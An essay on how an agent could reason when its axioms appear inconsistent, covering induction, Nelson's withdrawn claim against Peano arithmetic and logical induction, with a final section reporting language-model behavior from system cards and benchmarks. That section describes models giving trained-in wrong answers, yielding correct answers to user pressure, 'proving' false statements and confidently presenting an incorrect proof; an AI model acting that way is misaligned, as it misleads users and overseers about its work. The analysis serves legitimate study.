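Philosophers disagree about whether McGee's proposed counterexample refutes modus ponens or only shows that everyday "if" sentences are hard to interpret. The problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where "if" has a simpler meaning. Either way, McGee could question modus ponens for one kind of sentence while relying on it for others. An agent that stopped using it entirely would have difficulty finding out whether that was a mistake.

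### Judging one's rules by those same rules

Yudkowsky thinks all questioning of one's own reasoning is like this. To decide whether to trust his brain, he asks how well it has worked so far and what sort of process produced it, and he has to use the same brain to answer. Relying on a computer program instead would also be his own decision. He exempts no principle from examination. If one does badly by his current standards, he changes it and reexamines everything with the improved set.

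Yudkowsky recognizes that this resembles circular reasoning, and he offers a way to tell the two apart. A sheet of paper could have two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Anyone who believes the first sentence will believe the second. But no process connects the writing with the mass of helium, so the second sentence could be true only by coincidence. Yudkowsky can describe such a process for his belief that the future will resemble the past. The belief has led to successful predictions, and natural selection would have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite.

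The obvious test of this reply is an agent that does expect the opposite. After observing R red balls and W white ones, an ordinary inductive agent might use Laplace's rule and give the next ball a probability of (R + 1)/(R + W + 2) of being red. Yudkowsky describes an anti-inductive agent that uses (W + 1)/(R + W + 2), so the more red balls it sees, the less it expects another. After 9,998 sunrises in a row, it would give the next one a probability of 1 in 10,000.

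Suppose someone points out that the agent's rule has failed every morning. The agent judges the rule by the rule itself, so it takes 9,998 failures and no successes as a reason to expect a success. Yudkowsky has such creatures explain that they trust their method "because it's never worked for us before". The agent gives the rule a probability of 9,999/10,000 of working tomorrow, which equals its credence that the sun will not rise.

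The agent's credences do not violate the laws of probability either, but they depend on the order of events in a way that most people would find odd. The agent gives the sequence red, red, white a probability of 1/8, and red, white, red a probability of 1/6, although each contains two reds and one white. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that if an agent treats order as irrelevant in series of any length, then no sunrise in an unbroken run can lower its credence in the next one. This rules out the anti-inductive agent's method for anyone who accepts the assumption about order, but the anti-inductive agent rejects that assumption and can do so without contradiction.

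So an agent's rules can approve of themselves without being good rules. Yudkowsky grants that most possible minds would be wrong even after making their beliefs consistent, but answers that natural selection did not produce our minds at random. This answer relies on past experience. If the anti-inductive agent learned that minds like its own had always died out, it would expect them to flourish from now on. The answer therefore gives an inductive agent a good reason to keep reasoning as it does, but cannot persuade an agent that doesn't already reason inductively.

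The two agents still differ, because an anti-inductive agent that applies its rule to the rule's own record should trust it after failures and distrust it after successes. Suppose that sunny and rainy days always alternate, and that the agent always expects the opposite of the previous day's weather. Its rule now works every day, but the same rule implies that what worked yesterday will fail today. After a rainy day, the agent should expect sun because of the weather, and should also expect no sun because the rule has been working. It can avoid this contradiction only by not applying the rule to the rule's own record.

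An inductive agent can learn from experience that one of its methods has gone wrong. If its proof checker began accepting proofs that later turned out to contain mistakes, it would trust the checker less, whereas an anti-inductive agent, which expects past patterns to reverse, would trust the checker more after every mistake.

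## What an agent keeps and loses if its axioms fail

Suppose an agent's checker accepts a several-thousand-line proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA). If every line is correct, PA is inconsistent. The agent has to work out what went wrong, and it needs a way to keep reasoning in the meantime.

### Error, inconsistency or a common fault

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The agent thinks there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a local error, such as a bug that lets one bad step through, would produce such a file, and a 1 in 100 million chance that PA has a contradiction short enough for the agent to find. Either would explain the file, so the agent should consider an error 10,000 times more probable than an inconsistency.

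The agent then runs two more checkers, and both accept the file. Suppose each accepts a faulty derivation one time in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. Both would then accept a faulty derivation one time in a million and a correct one every time. The odds now favor inconsistency by 100 to 1.

However, a common fault may affect all the checks at once. They may share a damaged chip, someone may have tampered with the agent's inputs, or the agent may be misreading every result. If the prior chance of such a fault was 1 in a million, the agent should now have a credence of about 0.99 in a common fault, 0.01 in an inconsistency and 0.0001 in a local error.

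In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos traveling faster than light. The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same result. They later found that the same loose cable had affected the timing both times.

More checkers of the same kind would not help the agent, because they would be expected to accept the file whether the cause was a common fault or an inconsistency. The agent needs a check that the fault probably doesn't affect. Suppose mathematicians elsewhere go through a printed copy and accept it, and that if there were a common fault, they would do so only one time in 10,000. The odds then favor inconsistency again, by 100 to 1. But if the agent misreads every report it receives, it will misread theirs too, and someone else will have to repair the agent.

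These results depend heavily on the priors. In a LessWrong discussion, *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* (2011), one commenter had a credence of about 0.995 that PA is consistent. Suppose an agent agrees, and thinks that if PA is inconsistent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to find a contradiction. Its prior for a contradiction it can find is then 5 in a million, and after the first two extra checks it should favor inconsistency over a common fault by 5 to 1.

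### Nelson's announcement

The commenter was reacting to Edward Nelson's claim that PA, and even a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), is inconsistent. In *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, Baez (2011) described Nelson's plan, and other mathematicians examined it in the comments. Nelson distrusted mathematical induction because he thought its usual justification assumes that all the numbers already exist as a completed infinity.

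His argument began with a theorem of Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a number, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that for any suitable consistent theory there is a limit L such that the theory never proves that a particular number has complexity above L. If it did, a short program could search the theory's proofs for such a number and print it, so the number's complexity would be at most L. The program must contain a proof checker for the theory, so L must be larger than the length of that checker.

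Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used this to give a new proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so at least one number from 0 to 2^(L+1) has complexity above L.
2. Suppose exactly one does. Running all the short programs would eventually print every other number in the range, which would prove that the remaining one has complexity above L. Chaitin's theorem rules this out, so there are at least two.
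3. The same reasoning shows that there are at least three, then four, and so on, until there are more such numbers than there are numbers in the range.

The later steps assume that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency would reach this absurd conclusion. Nelson wanted to reach it without assuming consistency. He planned to carry out each step of the argument in a different restricted version of one weak theory, where each version could prove the previous one consistent.

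Terence Tao replied the same day, objecting that L must be larger than the proof checker for every version. A checker for a restricted version has to specify the restriction. The argument needs more than 2^L versions, so some restrictions take more than L bits to specify. A smaller theory can therefore need a longer checker, much as "the first 48,213 books in the library" is a longer description than "every book in the library".

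Nelson at first replied that he was working in one fixed theory, but he accepted the objection three days later. In *inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list, Nelson (2011) credited Tao and Daniel Tausk with finding an "irreparable error" and withdrew the claim. He added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem".

In a reply titled *inconsistency of P*, Friedman (2011) wrote that Nelson had indicated that a program had checked the proof, and asked how an incorrect proof had passed. Michael Blackmon had already asked Nelson to make his unfamiliar theorem prover available for review (quoted in Steinert-Threlkeld, 2011, *inconsistency of P*).

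Nelson had published an outline rather than a full derivation of 0 = 1, and outlines of surprising proofs often contain mistakes. If one in ten does, and the agent's prior for a contradiction was 1 in 100 million, the odds before anyone read the outline were 10 million to 1 in favor of a mistake. Monroe Eskew commented on Baez's post that Nelson's philosophical views were a further reason for doubt, though he later apologized. Such views may make a mistake in an outline more likely, but anyone could check a full formal derivation of a contradiction, and another commenter pointed out that it wouldn't matter how someone came up with it.

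### What follows from 0 = 1

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If an agent's axioms proved 0 = 1, the agent could multiply both sides by 500 to get 0 = 500, and conclude that a bridge required to carry 500 tons doesn't need to carry any weight.

Lucy, the machine that takes an action only if she can prove that it is good, could prove that every action is good if her axioms were inconsistent. She would take the first action for which she found a proof. An agent that believed everything it could prove from such axioms would believe every sentence and its negation, so its beliefs would give it no guidance. It is a theorem that these proofs would exist, but whether any future AI system would act on them is conjecture, because that depends on how people build it.

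Inconsistent axioms harm an agent only once it finds and uses a contradiction, which may be long after it adopts them. The first volume of Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* appeared in 1893. Its system was inconsistent, but nobody noticed until Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about his paradox in 1902. Every false statement about numbers could be derived in the system, but until then nobody had any reason to look for such a derivation.

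The fault was in Frege's Basic Law V, which allowed any condition to define a set. Frege proposed a weaker version in an appendix to his second volume, but logicians later showed that this also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. In his work on arithmetic, Frege had used the law mainly to derive the principle that two collections have the same number exactly when their members pair off one to one. The usual axioms for arithmetic still follow from that principle without Basic Law V. In the 1980s, George Boolos proved that the principle is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is.

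Most mathematicians kept calculating as before. Their confidence in simple sums had not come from Frege's axioms, so the failure of those axioms gave them little reason to doubt the sums.

Similarly, in 1935 Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser found a contradiction in a system of logic by Alonzo Church. Church kept the part about defining and applying functions, the lambda calculus, and he and Rosser proved it consistent. It later became a basis for programming languages.

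Frege's proofs showed which results depended on Basic Law V, so later logicians could recover the others. An agent that keeps its theorems but deletes their proofs could not tell which ones depended on a failed axiom. It would have to prove the theorems again or doubt all of them.

### A logical inductor with contradictory input

A logical inductor also depends on proofs being consistent, though it does not act on them directly. *Logical Induction* treats a credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Each day, a deductive process gives the inductor a finite set of proved sentences. The process can add sentences to this set but never removes any.

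A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. We judge whether a trader is beating the inductor by valuing the trader's shares in every compatible world. A world is any assignment of true or false to sentences that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It is compatible if it makes all the proved sentences true. A trader exploits the inductor if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound over time. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

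Suppose the deductive process delivers both a sentence and its negation on day 400. No world makes both true, so there are no compatible worlds from that day on, and only the first 399 days count toward exploitation. A trader holds finitely many shares on each of those days, so their possible value has an upper limit. Therefore no trader exploits the inductor, whatever computable prices it sets. It could give credence 1 to 0 = 1, or switch every credence between 0 and 1 each day, and still meet the definition of an inductor. The paper's guarantees of good behavior, such as the guarantee that each credence settles down over time, assume a consistent theory, so they do not apply.

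The paper also gives an algorithm for setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and this algorithm needs repair when the input is contradictory. One step limits a trader's bets by taking the lowest of a set of numbers, one for each compatible world. If there are no compatible worlds, the set is empty and has no lowest number. A programmer could add a rule for this, but the definition of a logical inductor would give no reason to prefer one rule to another.

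By contrast, a logical inductor can recover from bad credences of its own. The paper proves that if someone ruins its credences on the 23rd day, for example by setting them all to 0, it is still a logical inductor. It can recover because it can still use its input to tell good bets from bad ones.

An agent can limit the damage by starting with an inductor that receives only theorems of pure logic, then conditioning on the axioms of PA, adding more of them each day. The paper proves that if those axioms are consistent, the conditional credences form a logical inductor for PA. If they are inconsistent, the inductor's credence in them goes to 0. Once it is 0, the paper's convention gives every sentence a conditional credence of 1. But the original credences are unaffected, so the agent can return to them and condition on weaker axioms. The agent still has to trust its logic and whatever supplies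 the theorems.

### Retreating to weaker axioms

If PA is inconsistent, so is ZFC, because every theorem of PA is a theorem of ZFC. Baez points out that the axioms Gentzen used to prove PA consistent would also be inconsistent. The agent would have to move to a theory weaker than PA.

The derivation of 0 = 1 would help the agent choose which axioms to keep. PA allows induction for statements that combine "for all" and "there exists", however complicated the combination, but any one derivation uses only finitely many cases of induction. If this derivation uses induction only for complicated statements, the agent can keep induction for simple ones.

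Logicians have studied how much mathematics can be proved from weaker axioms. One such system, WKL₀, proves that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum and that a wide class of differential equations have solutions. It also proves Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which *Logical Induction* uses to set prices. In the 1970s, Harvey Friedman proved a result which implies that WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is. An agent could therefore give up PA and keep much of the mathematics used in physics and engineering. The stronger claim that such systems cover nearly all applied mathematics is not a theorem, but logicians support it by working through the standard results one at a time.

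If Nelson had been right, the agent would have had to fall back on a system weaker than PRA, because what he attacked was part of PRA. Nelson hoped to keep addition and multiplication but doubted exponentiation. In a passage quoted in *Exponentiation goes wrong first*, he explains that a weak system can prove that any particular number is safe to use as an exponent, but not that raising one safe number to the power of another always gives a safe number. The obstacle is that exponentiation is not associative. For example, (2²)³ is 64, but 2 to the power 2³ is 256.

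A typewriter with 80 symbols can fill a page of 5,000 spaces in 80⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways. Nelson wondered whether such a number exists. An agent can write it out in about 9,500 digits, but nobody could count to it. A theorem by Stephen Bellantoni, Stephen Cook and Daniel Leivant suggests that an agent that gave up such numbers would lose little in practice. If the agent allows repeated calculation only on numbers that have already been constructed, the functions that remain are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time, which include most of the calculations that engineers and banks need.

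The agent would lose more in theoretical work. Timothy Chow, commenting on Baez's post, discussed Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction. Many statements that PRA proves equivalent to "Robinson arithmetic is consistent" are not equivalent in Robinson arithmetic itself, so an agent that retreated to that system would find it hard even to state the question that made it retreat.

Levy would object to choosing a stopping place just because it is convenient. He sees no reason, for instance, to accept 17th-order arithmetic but not 18th-order. On his view, an agent that lost trust in the idea of an arbitrary natural number would have two main positions left, finitism and ultrafinitism. A finitist thinks that statements about finite ranges of numbers, even enormous ones, are definitely true or false, but doubts this for statements about all numbers. An ultrafinitist doubts it even for finite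 ranges. Levy recounts that Friedman once asked the ultrafinitist Alexander Esenin-Volpin whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³. Esenin-Volpin said yes each time but took longer over each answer.

Levy's objection is weaker when the agent has an actual derivation of 0 = 1. The derivation shows that certain cases of induction are jointly inconsistent, which gives the agent a reason to accept only weaker cases. The agent still cannot be sure that the remaining axioms are consistent, because much of the evidence for them also supported PA.

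### Spreading credence over several theories

An agent can prepare for its axioms to fail by dividing its credence among theories. The LessWrong commenter gave credence 0.995 to the consistency of PA and 0.99 to that of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If PA is inconsistent, so is ZF, so these figures imply a credence of 0.005 that both are inconsistent and 0.005 that only ZF is.

Suppose the commenter also thought that if PA is inconsistent, there is a one in ten chance that PRA is too. Their credence in PRA's consistency would start at 0.9995 and fall to 0.9 if they accepted a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. They would still have good reason to use PRA, though with more caution.

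An inductor that starts from pure logic divides its credence in a similar way. *Logical Induction* proves that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, the inductor's credence that all of them hold does not go to 0. So after PA fails, consistent alternatives still have some weight. But that weight may be tiny, and the theorem does not guarantee that the theories people find useful get more of it than others. Pure logic also doesn't determine what "+" means, so a high credence in a set of axioms need not be a credence about ordinary addition.

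Dividing its credence among theories also makes more work for the agent. For an important decision, it has to check which theories support each result it relies on. If the theories all rely on the same faulty proof checker, dividing credence among them doesn't protect the agent from that fault.

### Logics that tolerate contradictions

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence. The proof that a contradiction implies everything relies on inferring B from "A or B" and not-A. Many paraconsistent logics reject this inference because, if A were both true and false, "A or B" and not-A could both be true while B was false.

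But agents use that step all the time. If an agent knows that either the chip or the derivation is faulty, and then finds that the chip is fine, it will want to conclude that the derivation is faulty. Without some restricted form of the rule, it would have trouble finding the source of its contradiction.

Rejecting the step also does not make 0 = 1 harmless, because the agent can still multiply both sides by 500 and get 0 = 500 using only algebra. The agent needs a version of arithmetic in which 0 = 1 cannot be derived. In the 1970s, Robert Meyer built a version of PA on a paraconsistent logic and proved by elementary means that 0 = 1 is not a theorem of it. He and Friedman later proved that this system lacks some theorems of PA, so an agent that switched to it would also lose those theorems.

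Squark's evidence logic keeps all the derivations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose the shortest proof that 0 is not 1 takes 50 bits, and the shortest derivation of 0 = 1 takes 10,000. The agent would remain almost certain that 0 is not 1, because the short proof has 2⁹⁹⁵⁰ times the weight of the long derivation.

Evidence logic protects long proofs of difficult theorems much less well than short calculations. If the formal proof of the six-prime theorem takes a million bits, much shorter derivations of both the theorem and its negation go through the contradiction, and these would have nearly all the weight. The agent's credence in the theorem would then depend mainly on the lengths of the theorem and its negation in bits, which have nothing to do with whether the theorem is true.

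### Pausing until the fault is found

The agent could also stop acting on the doubtful axioms while it looks for the mistake. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, every line of a correct derivation is true. A derivation of 0 = 1 ends in a false line, so the agent can look for the first false line.

This works well for the earlier argument that 2 = 1. If a and b are both 1, every line is true until a + b = b, so the mistake must be in the step that led to that line. But a line in a derivation from PA may make a claim about all numbers. The agent may be unable to tell whether such a line is true, and may then have to examine each step and each case of induction instead.

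A complete pause could be dangerous. If the agent controls a medicine pump, stopping may harm the patient more than relying on a few sums would. Anyone able to produce convincing false contradictions could also stop the agent whenever they liked. The agent would usually do better to keep using results it can confirm by direct calculation and suspend only those that depend on the doubtful steps. To do this, it must know which steps each result depends on.

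### An agent that nothing can correct

If a designer made the agent certain of PA to avoid these difficulties, the agent in the original example would give inconsistency a credence of 0. After the two extra checks, it would be almost certain of a shared fault. Each further confirmation would make it more certain of this, and it might conclude that the mathematicians who confirmed the derivation were part of a plot.

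An agent that was instead certain of its hardware and inputs would mistakenly rule out a fault shared by all the checkers, so after the same checks it would favor the inconsistency of PA by 100 to 1. Anyone who could corrupt all the checkers could make it abandon PA. An agent that was certain of both its axioms and its hardware would blame a local error no matter how many checkers accepted the file.

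There is a reasonable argument for fixed axioms. With the original numbers, an agent that never gave up PA would be right about 99% of the time in this situation, and nobody could trick it into giving up arithmetic. But the designer can get nearly the same stability by giving the agent a very high credence that PA is consistent. A prior of 1 in 100 million for a contradiction has almost no effect on ordinary decisions, and the agent can still change its mind because of the printed copy.

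Baez thought Nelson was probably wrong that PA is inconsistent, but he was glad Nelson was looking for a contradiction, because if PA is inconsistent and everyone believes otherwise, it will take a long time to find out. Baez suspected that only people with strong and unusual views would do the necessary work. The same may be true of future AI systems, although this is conjecture. If they all shared one set of axioms and were certain of it, none of them would have a reason to look for a contradiction.

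## What has been observed when language models doubt correct mathematics

Developers train a language model such as Anthropic's Claude to predict text, then train it further by rewarding good answers. Its arithmetic comes from both stages, and nobody writes axioms or credences into it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, describing its abilities and safety test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains an unusually clear record of a model that calculated the right answer and then gave a wrong one.

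### A wrong answer that training rewarded

During training, a language model working on a problem about the area S of a triangle reached the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first wrote 48, then multiplied again and got 24, then gave 48 as its final answer. It noticed the mistake but repeated it several times, complaining in capital letters that it had just typed 48 and suggesting that a demon had possessed it. Its final response correctly derives S = 24, then gives the area as 48 in the next sentence.

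Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem, a grader compares its answer with a stored label, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The label for this problem was 48, so training had rewarded the wrong answer. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

Researchers also traced the model's answer of 48 back to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of internal activity that they associate with producing that answer. The feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. They then used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For one token (a word or part of a word) in the problem statement, the oracle's descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

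Both results suggest that the model had memorized 48 as the answer to this problem. The early activity of the "say 48" feature is hard to explain if 48 came from a slip in the multiplication. But both results concern a single transcript, and the oracle can make mistakes. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model then writes 24.

One instance of the model, interviewed before release, described thrashing as something external to its reasoning overriding its computation. This fits the other evidence but adds little to it, because Anthropic had shown some of the interviewed instances a draft of the system card. "External" is also misleading, since the same network produces both the memorized answer and the multiplication.

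### How a reward differs from evidence

An inductive agent could also have to choose between its own calculation and an answer key. Suppose it trusts the equation −½S = −12 and multiplies both sides by −2 to get S = 24, but the key gives 48. Then either the key or the multiplication is wrong. Suppose also that keys are wrong for one problem in 50, and that the agent gets a multiplication this simple wrong once in 10,000 times. If a wrong key is as likely to give 48 as a wrong multiplication is to give 24, the odds are about 200 to 1 that the key is wrong. The agent should keep its answer and trust the key a little less.

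The training algorithm makes 48 a more probable answer to this problem however good the model is at multiplying. It does not weigh the label against the model's own calculation, and the model cannot do so either, because it does not normally see the label. Rewarding 48 again makes it more probable still, whereas an inductive agent would learn nothing from reading the same answer key a second time. A trained network therefore need not update as the formal models do, even when its written reasoning resembles the weighing of evidence.

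It is also unclear whether the language model ever doubted that the area was 24. The formal models assume that one set of credences determines both what an agent concludes and how it bets. No single credence fits this model's behavior, because its final answer, treated as a bet, implies that it was confident of 48, while its repeated calculations imply that it was confident of 24.

Another possibility is that the model believed the answer was 24 and deliberately wrote 48 to get the reward. The published excerpts describe 48 as a slip, and the model would not have needed to keep correcting itself if it had decided to give the rewarded answer. This counts against a deliberate strategy, though a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain its answer.

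### Answer thrashing in later models

Anthropic saw thrashing again in Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that it occurred in about one training transcript in 10,000, around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate for Opus 4.6 of very roughly one in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave its intended answer, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty one.

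The later card also revises the explanation. In some cases, the model kept writing one variable name in computer code while trying to write another. Anthropic concluded that memorized sequences of any kind can cause thrashing, and that a wrong label isn't always the cause. The explanation of the triangle case still holds, because the researchers knew that label was wrong.

*Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, suggests that the mistake keeps recurring because a model that predicts text may predict that a mistake will happen again once it has happened. A language model generates each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words, so after several lines in which someone tries to write 24 and writes 48, another 48 is a natural continuation. This could explain why thrashing lasts so long, but not why the first 48 appeared.

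Researchers also measured internal activity associated with emotions. In Opus 4.6, a feature related to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress. In Mythos Preview, they averaged activity across 40 examples of thrashing. Activity associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. These measurements do not show how confident the model was in either answer.

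Anthropic did not see this kind of distress when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot work, and it expected thrashing to be rare outside training for both models. This is plausible, since few users will ask a question for which the model has memorized a wrong answer. However, the rate of thrashing probably understates how often training overrides a correct calculation. A model that had learned the answer 48 thoroughly enough might give it without thrashing, and a search for distressed text would miss the error.

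### Changing one's mind thirty times

Claude Opus 4.7 had a related problem with a biology question. According to Keegan, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, with better coding, better vision*, the model second-guessed its answer for 25,000 words, with profanity and exclamations in capitals. The system card discusses this under "Extreme uncertainty". Mild forms of the behavior occurred in about 0.1% of responses, similar to the rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

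Here the model could not settle on an answer, whereas in the triangle case it could calculate the answer in one step but kept failing to write it down. Mathematics is not the cause of this indecision, which also arises in biology and programming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a transcript in which the model repeatedly makes a "final" decision about which network addresses a program should recognize, then reopens it.

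Such episodes became rarer over the course of Opus 4.8's training. Anthropic believes the model really did become less uncertain and frustrated, because it had not been penalized for expressing either. This inference is reasonable, since a penalty could have taught the model to hide its hesitation without reducing it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives a more precise measure, counting an episode as sustained uncertainty if the model commits to an answer and then goes back on it at least ten times. The rate was above 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8 but never exceeded 4% for Opus 5. The 0.1% figure for Opus 4.7 uses a different definition, so these rates do not show that the problem became more common after that model.

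In one transcript, Opus 5 was solving a probability problem with two defensible interpretations, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5. It switched between them 30 times before choosing. At one point it called the choice 50-50, or perhaps 55-45 one way or the other depending on its mood.

A credence near 0.5 may have been reasonable, since the wording of the problem did not settle which interpretation was right. If the credence in 1/3 moved back and forth between 0.45 and 0.55, the favored answer would change each time the credence passed 0.5. Thirty changes of answer could therefore come from very small changes in credence. These are much smaller than the changes in the agent whose credence a troll drives from near 0 to near 1 with a series of correct proofs.

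The model still reasoned badly, because it kept repeating the same considerations after it had stopped learning anything new from them. An inductive agent with a credence of 0.55 in one answer can give that answer and mention the other. Checking again is worthwhile only if it might reveal something, such as an overlooked phrase in the problem. Otherwise the agent has no more reason to keep checking than to follow Hume's regress.

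A model may be unsure of an answer even when it sounds confident. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 sounded sure of answers it was unsure of, and did so more often than the company had expected. Counting changes of mind will miss these cases, just as counting distressed transcripts will miss wrong answers given calmly.

A different transcript shows correct mathematics that gets nowhere. Opus 4.6 was trying to evaluate an integral I and derived

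I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4)

The right-hand side simplifies to I, so the equation is true whatever the value of the integral. The model complained that it had found another tautology, and a feature associated with frustration became active. But it had no reason to doubt its algebra. An equation that holds for every value of I is not evidence for any particular value, so it should not change an agent's credences about the integral.

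### Giving in to a user

Pressure can also come from the person asking the question. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to the answers. When an answer was right, the objection argued for a wrong one. The models changed from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%. Objections that included citations caused the most changes from right to wrong.

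Giving some weight to an objection is sensible, and these models often improved their answers by doing so. A citation is also normally better evidence than a bare denial. But if the model can check a piece of algebra in a few lines, the check should usually count for more than a reference it has not read. We can't tell from the experiment whether a model that abandoned a right answer had lowered its credence in it or had only learned that users like agreement. All three models are also far behind current ones, so the percentages may no longer apply.

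In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked language models to prove false statements. To create the statements, they had a language model alter problems from advanced mathematics competitions held in 2025, and an expert reviewed the results. Another language model judged the responses. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but it still accepted the false statement and offered a "proof" 29% of the time. Warnings in the prompt and further training reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

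Models were more likely to do this on problems whose original, true versions they could not solve. This suggests that some of the failures came from weak mathematics rather than from abandoning a correct result. Models have become much better at mathematics since GPT-5 was released in August 2025. That should make it easier for them to find a counterexample, but they may still not report it to a user who asked for a proof.

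Being asked to prove a statement is some evidence that it is true. Suppose 98% of the statements that people ask an agent to prove are true, and the agent finds proofs of 80% of the true ones and none of the false ones. If it fails to find a proof, its credence that the statement is true should fall only from 0.98 to about 0.91. It can still expect the statement to be true, but it should say that it has no proof. *BrokenMath* gives models only false statements, so this otherwise sensible expectation is wrong every time. If the agent finds a counterexample, it should conclude that the statement is false.

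Anthropic describes a case of this kind in Mythos Preview. Someone asked the model to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model soon noticed that necessary information was missing, but tried to prove the inequality anyway. After repeated failures, it set the free variables to zero, which at best proves a trivial special case. It went over this approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

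Internal activity associated with desperation rose during the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled on the special case. Anthropic reports that such activity sometimes came before other undesirable behavior, including attempts to get a reward without doing the task properly. This is suggestive, but the timing alone does not show that the activity caused the bad proof. The user's request for a proof could also explain why the model kept trying.

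### Doubting an answer and doubting arithmetic

None of these models lost confidence in the axioms of arithmetic. In the triangle problem, Opus 4.6 did not question whether multiplying both sides of an equation by −2 keeps them equal. A test closer to the earlier example would give a model a long derivation of 0 = 1 with a well-hidden mistake, then tell it that more and more independent checkers had accepted the derivation. Researchers could ask it to bet on PA's consistency, the checkers' reliability and simple sums, to see which beliefs changed. They would also need to vary the rewards and the wording, because a model might say that arithmetic had failed to please the person asking.

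However, the triangle transcript contains a contradiction. If S is both 24 and 48, then 0 = 24, and an agent that accepted every consequence of its statements would accept every sentence of arithmetic. Opus 4.6 did not do this. A language model does not automatically work out all the consequences of what it writes, so one contradictory answer need not affect its other calculations.

Enough wrong labels might also make the model worse at problems that have no logical connection with the triangle, because rewarding the answer 48 changes parts of the network that the model may also use for those problems. These transcripts don't establish this conjecture, but developers could test it by training one copy of a model with correct labels and another with some wrong ones, then comparing them on problems that neither copy had seen.
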